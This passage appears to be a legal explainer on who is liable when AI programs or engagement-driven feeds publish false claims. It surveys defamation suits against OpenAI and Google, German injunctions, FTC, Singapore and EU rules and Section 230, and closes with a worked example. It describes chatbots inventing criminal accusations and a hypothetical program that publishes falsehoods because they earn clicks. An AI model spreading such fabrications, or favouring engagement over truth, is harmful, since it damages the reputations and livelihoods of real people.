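Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, public officials and public figures suing for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court has interpreted reckless disregard as having serious doubts about the statement's truth. Despite its name, the test does not concern spite. For private individuals, *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) lets states choose a lower standard, usually negligence, as long as they require some fault.

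The Supreme Court held in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) that publishing a defamatory story to increase profits is not enough to prove actual malice, although deliberately avoiding the truth can be. A public figure suing a company for defamation would therefore need more than evidence that it trained its program to maximise views.

#### Walters v. OpenAI

The first important ruling on defamation by a language model came in May 2025, when a Georgia court dismissed radio host Mark Walters's claim against OpenAI. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it falsely replied that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the reply as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters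 v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that ChatGPT's warnings about errors counted against Walters, as did the journalist's admission that he hadn't believed the reply.

Walters also failed to prove fault. Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host’s Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) reports that he was a public figure and could not show actual malice. The court didn't find negligence either. It rejected the idea that OpenAI was at fault just for offering a program that sometimes makes mistakes, since that would make the company liable however careful it was.

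This reasoning gives less protection to a program that publishes news-like stories. The journalist could check ChatGPT's summary against the complaint, but someone scrolling past a headline has nothing to check it against and may see no warning. A program that makes mistakes despite its developer's efforts also differs from one that publishes falsehoods more often because they get more clicks.

#### Wolf River Electric v. Google

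Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026) quotes the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. According to the complaint, none of the sources Google cited contained this claim.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes Wolf River's suit against Google as considerably stronger than earlier cases, because the company doesn't appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of lost business. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract after seeing the claim. Wolf River has estimated its total losses at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota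 state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The ruling did not decide whether Google was at fault.

#### The Starbuck suits

Robby Starbuck, an American activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the Capitol riot of January 2021. They settled within four months, so no court ruled on whether Meta was liable. He sued Google that October over 22 statements by its AI products, including false accusations of sexual assault and a made-up criminal record.

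In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the second suit, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage, Delaware courts assume the claimant's allegations are true and ask only whether the claimant could succeed. For the purposes of its motion, Google accepted that AI output can be defamatory. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Google defamed anyone.

Starbuck alleges that Google's AI said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a bias deliberately engineered to harm people like him. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe a program he otherwise called untruthful. Adams let both allegations stand because the program's statements might have been true. Such statements are weak evidence, though, because a language model can invent a statistic about itself as easily as it can invent a person's criminal conviction.

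Starbuck's letters to Google may matter more. He sent two complaints to its legal department before the program made any of the 22 statements. Actual malice must be "brought home" to the people in a company who are responsible for a publication, and Adams thought those people might have read the letters and done nothing.

The actual malice requirement creates an odd incentive when a program writes the text. An editor who doubts a story about a politician and prints it anyway may have acted with actual malice. If a company publishes the same story without anybody reading it, there may be no one who had doubts. The politician then has a weaker case against the company, even though it took less care than the editor. Complaints partly correct this, because once an employee receives one, the company can no longer say that nobody knew.

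James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is relying on similar evidence in his defamation suit against Google. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of the suit proceed in September 2026. Keene's amended complaint, filed the next month, alleges that AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence, and that false statements continued long after he told Google about them. He has not yet had to prove these allegations.

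### Defamation without fault

Publishers in some countries can be liable for defamation even if they took every reasonable precaution. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a British newspaper printed a comic sketch about a churchwarden, Artemus Jones, misbehaving in France. The author said he had made the character up, but a real barrister with the same name sued and won £1,750. The House of Lords upheld the award, holding that the newspaper's lack of intent was no defence.

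English law has since added a requirement of serious harm to reputation, and defences for publications in the public interest and for some people who only pass a statement on. In Canada, too, claimants generally don't have to prove fault. Search Engine Journal reports that the musician Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI Overview that falsely connected him to criminal offences and allegedly cost him a concert. His case may be easier than Starbuck's because he shouldn't need to prove what anyone at Google was thinking.

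#### German rulings on AI summaries

German courts have gone further than American courts in treating AI text as the company's own. In May 2026, Munich's regional court (LG München I, 2026) issued a preliminary injunction over Google AI Overviews that described two publishers as running subscription scams. The summaries appeared when someone searched for a publisher's name with the German for "fraud scheme", a term Google's search box had suggested. They began with "Yes" and connected the publishers to unrelated companies.

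Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, but none of the pages it linked to made this connection. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements because the program had organised, evaluated and reworded the material, and only Google controlled the program. The court also rejected the argument that readers could check the links, because a publisher is liable for a false headline even if the facts are available elsewhere.

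German law doesn't require fault for an injunction like this one, but damages generally require intent or negligence. For the injunction, courts judge a statement by how a sensible audience would understand it, not by what the speaker meant. The judges did not decide whether Google had a duty to check a summary before receiving a complaint, because the publishers had complained and a similar summary still appeared eight days later. The ruling is preliminary, but Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims.

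Other German courts have reached different results on different facts:

- In September 2025, Hamburg's regional court ordered xAI to stop spreading a false claim by its chatbot Grok. LG Hamburg quotes the post, a reply to an X user, which claimed that the campaign group Campact got much of its money from the federal government.
- The same month, a Frankfurt court found that an AI Overview about a medical procedure wasn't false when read in full. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* notes that the court still accepted that Google could be liable for summaries that were.
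- In June 2026 a Berlin court, LG Berlin II (2026), considered a perfume company's complaint about AI answers on imitations of its scents. The court rejected its claims under trademark and unfair competition law.

The Berlin judges thought users see AI summaries as compilations of information from other websites, so they didn't treat the summaries as Google's own commercial statements. The law firm Grünecker prefers this approach in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) and warns that making search companies liable for every answer could lead them to remove too much.

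The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich case concerned reputational damage from claims that appeared in none of the sources, while the Berlin case concerned commercial law. A court could reasonably treat an invented claim as more the company's own than a faithful summary of someone else's claim. Under that distinction, Google Discover's false headline about the drone ban would count as invented.

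### Regulators' rules that need no intent

#### Deceptive commercial practices

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in American commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it could affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company intended to mislead anyone.

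The FTC and the courts have already applied this rule to fake news. In 2011 the FTC sued the operators of ten groups of websites that imitated news reports to sell acai berry weight-loss products. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring LeadClick, a company that managed a network of marketers, to give up $11.9 million for its role in a similar scheme. The court confirmed that liability did not require intent to deceive, but LeadClick could be liable for content written by others only if it knew about the deception and either took part in it or had the power to control it.

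The view-maximising program writes stories to advertise a product, so the Act could well apply to those stories. The Act would be much harder to use against an ordinary news site that earns money from other companies' advertisements, because a false news report isn't normally a claim about anything the site sells.

In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to produce false product reviews, and imposed an order on the company. It cancelled the order in December 2025 after concluding that the complaint didn't show a violation. A company that supplies a text generator to others therefore seems to face less risk from the FTC than one that uses a generator to sell its own products.

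#### Singapore's correction orders

Under a 2019 law in Singapore, a minister can order anyone who has communicated a false statement of fact to publish a correction, if the minister thinks a correction is in the public interest. The order can apply even if the person had no reason to think the statement was false. Ignoring the order is a crime. Separate offences for spreading falsehoods do require that the person knew or had reason to believe the statement was false.

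The government issued its first order in November 2019, to an opposition politician who had written on Facebook about state investments. Days later, the editor of the *States Times Review*, who lived in Australia, refused to correct a post. The government then ordered Facebook to attach a notice to it, and Facebook complied.

These correction orders suit misinformation spread without intent to deceive, because they inform readers without punishing anyone for an honest mistake. But a minister first decides what is false. People can challenge an order in court, though they usually have to publish the correction in the meantime.

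#### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how platforms work instead of holding them responsible for each story. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must regularly assess "systemic risks", which include harm to civic debate, elections, public health and fundamental rights. The assessment must cover their recommender systems, which choose what users see, and they must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find.

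The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest of these laws to addressing engagement optimisation directly. A platform can break the rules by failing to examine what its ranking promotes, even if every post is legal and nobody meant to mislead. The European Commission could ask, for example, whether a platform had tested what happens to misleading posts when its ranking gives more or less weight to replies or reshares. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

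Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over election risks, including those from its recommender system, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and restrictions on researchers' access to data, not for promoting false posts. In January 2026 the Commission extended an investigation of X to cover its switch to a recommender system based on Grok. The next month, it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing features such as infinite scroll and personalised recommendations.

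### Hosting, ranking and writing under Section 230

An American claimant who can prove fault may still lose because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996. A company is protected against most civil claims if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. Does it provide or use an online service?
2. Does the claim treat it as the publisher or speaker of some information?
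3. Did someone else provide that information?

Hosting is the simplest case. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), a federal appeals court held that platforms keep this protection even after they learn of the lie. Under the DSA, by contrast, hosts can lose their protection if they know about illegal content and don't act quickly.

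Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for information it was responsible, even in part, for creating or developing. A publisher that tests four of its own headlines therefore gets no protection for any of them. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, think that Section 230 doesn't cover AI-generated content either. This seems right for the claim about Wolf River if no source contained it. A program that accurately repeats a user's false post is a harder case, because someone else provided the falsehood. Google's motion to dismiss Starbuck's suit didn't rely on Section 230.

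Advertising tools fall in between, because the customer supplies some of the text and the platform's program supplies the rest. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a California court let claims over advertisements proceed on the theory that a platform can become a "creator" of unlawful content through its AI tools. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that the ruling doesn't bind other courts and made no findings of fact. If other judges adopt the theory, a platform whose program adds a false statement to an advertiser's text could lose its protection from liability for that statement.

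#### The split over ranking

Liability is most disputed for ranking. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" from a video that TikTok had recommended to the girl. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case go ahead. It reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, and that Section 230 protects companies only from liability for other people's expression. The court suggested that it might have ruled differently if the girl had searched for the video.

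Other appeals courts disagree. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit held that arranging and recommending users' posts is part of publishing them, and in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) the Fourth Circuit took a similar view. In October 2025, the Supreme Court declined to review the Fourth Circuit's decision, leaving the disagreement in place.

A weakness in the Third Circuit's reasoning is that every publisher's choice of what to publish expresses something. If choosing a post made it the platform's own speech, Section 230 would protect little of what publishers do. But recommending a video to a child who never asked for it goes well beyond storing it. Even where *Anderson* applies, someone suing over a false post would have to prove a claim such as defamation, and a court might not regard a recommendation as a statement that the post is true.

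#### The free speech argument

The Third Circuit took the idea that ranking is expression from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate content. The majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, so the First Amendment limits the government's power to interfere. That limit would make it hard for an American regulator to order platforms to demote legal but misleading stories.

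However, the majority left open how to treat an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour and has no content standards of its own, as a pure engagement optimiser would. If such a feed is not expressive, the government has more freedom to regulate it. X's feed doesn't quite fit this description because it filters out spam and gore. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit largely refused to block a California law restricting personalised feeds for children, because NetChoice, an industry group, had not shown that all such feeds are expressive.

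Platforms can find it awkward to claim protection under both the First Amendment and Section 230, because they describe ranking as their own expression for the first and emphasise that the posts belong to others for the second. The two claims aren't necessarily inconsistent, since a newspaper's letters page also expresses the editor's choices through other people's words. But the argument that ranking is a platform's own expression worked against TikTok in *Anderson*.

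#### The 2026 verdicts on product design

Some claimants have avoided Section 230 by suing over a platform's design instead of its content. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a total of $6 million to a young woman who said that using their apps since childhood had damaged her mental health. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law, in a case about child safety. Both companies said they would appeal.

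These verdicts concern harm to users, not false news, but they show that juries are willing to hold companies responsible for features that increase engagement, even without proof that anyone wanted to hurt a child. A person defamed by a popular post would have difficulty using the same approach, because the harm comes from what the post says, whereas infinite scroll might keep someone awake whatever is on the screen.

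### One headline under each rule

Suppose a company uses the view-maximising program to advertise a water filter. The program writes a false claim, "Engineer Dana Holt hid poison in Eastmere's water", and the company's website publishes it without anybody reading it first. A very large social network ranks a link to the story highly because people click on it, and a resident who believes the story shares the link. Holt, who is not a public figure, loses her job.

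The table shows the likely result under each rule before anyone complains, assuming that the rule's country has jurisdiction and that the program's state of mind doesn't count.

| Rule | State of mind required | Company | Social network | Resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British false communications offence | Knowledge of falsity and intent to harm | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| American defamation, private figure | Usually negligence | Probably liable, having made no checks | Protected by Section 230 in most courts; open to argument after *Anderson* | Protected by Section 230 for sharing the link |
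| English defamation | None for the author or publisher | Liable if the harm is serious and no defence applies | Probably not, since Holt can sue the company | Possibly liable for repeating the claim |
| German injunction | None | Must stop | Probably no duty yet | Must stop if the post adopts the claim |
| FTC Act | None for the company's own claims | Liable if the story is likely to mislead people into buying the filter | Probably not | No |
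| Singapore correction order | None | Can receive an order if it is in the public interest | Can receive an order to display a correction | Can receive an order |
| Digital Services Act | None | No systemic-risk duty, unless its site is very large | Must assess and reduce the wider risk, but one headline doesn't prove a breach | No |

If Holt were Eastmere's mayor, her American claim would probably fail at this point, because nobody at the company knew the story was false or seriously doubted it. Her English claim would be much less affected. The company might argue that the story was in the public interest, but it would have to show that it reasonably believed so, which would be difficult when nobody there had read the story.

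Suppose Holt emails her test results to the company and the network on Monday, and the story is still online on Thursday. If the employee responsible for the website read her email and ignored it, that is some evidence of actual malice, though an American court might look mainly at what the company knew when it first published the story. In the EU, the network risks losing its protection as a host if her email made clear that the story was illegal. In most American courts, Section 230 would still protect the network even if its staff had read her email. The British offence would still not apply unless somebody who knew the story was false sent it again, intending to cause harm.
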